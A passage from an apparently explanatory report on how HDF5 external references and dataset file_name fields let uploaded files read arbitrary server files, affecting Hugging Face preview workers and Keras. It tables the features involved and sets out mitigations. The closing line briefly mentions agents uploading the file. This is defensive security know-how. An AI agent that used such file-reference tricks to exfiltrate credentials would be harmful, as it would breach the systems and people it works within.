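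This is a more likely danger for a training team than the preview attack. A team that downloads a dataset, cleans it and publishes the new version would expose the file even without running a preview service. An HDF5 array with an external reference could do the same if the team converted it to another format before publishing, though nobody has reported a case.

| Feature | What it can open | Where it caused a flaw |
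|---|---|---|
| HDF5 external storage | Any file the program can read | Hugging Face's preview workers, Keras |
| HDF5 external links | Objects in other HDF5 files | Keras |
| HDF5 virtual datasets | Arrays in other HDF5 files | Keras, after the first fix |
| `file_name` in a dataset folder | Any file the program can read | Hugging Face Datasets |

### Limiting what a file can open

Hugging Face changed how its dataset-processing software handles external references and closed the template injection route. It also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. According to noze, it blocked its workers from the cloud address that supplies temporary credentials.

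For other services, the HDF Group advises rejecting external storage unless a job needs it, or allowing only approved directories. It recommends the same policy for external links, virtual datasets and plugins (compiled code that the library can load while reading a file). Keras's second flaw shows why the policy has to cover all of them, since its developers had blocked one kind of reference but missed another.

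Rejecting references depends on knowing every feature that can open a file, while isolation also protects against the ones a team has missed. A worker that can access only the uploaded file cannot return anything else, whatever path the file contains. Hatagale also recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of environment variables, because child processes inherit them. Starting the parser with an empty environment helps, but on Linux a process can usually read the environment of another process under the same account. The parser therefore needs its own account or container, separate from the program that holds the credentials.

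These measures also limit the harm from a memory error. They require some extra work to pass files in and rows out, which matters less for a preview of a few rows than for a loader feeding a large training run.

The HDF5 library could make it easier to refuse external storage. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the HDF Group asks developers which features a special mode for untrusted files should allow, and whether their work needs external storage at all. A stricter default would protect programs whose developers have never heard of external storage, but it could break scientific archives that have relied on the feature for decades. The HDF Group (2026) had finished an internal draft of a broad security assessment of HDF5 on July 4, a week before the agents uploaded their file, and published the 219-page final version on August 31.
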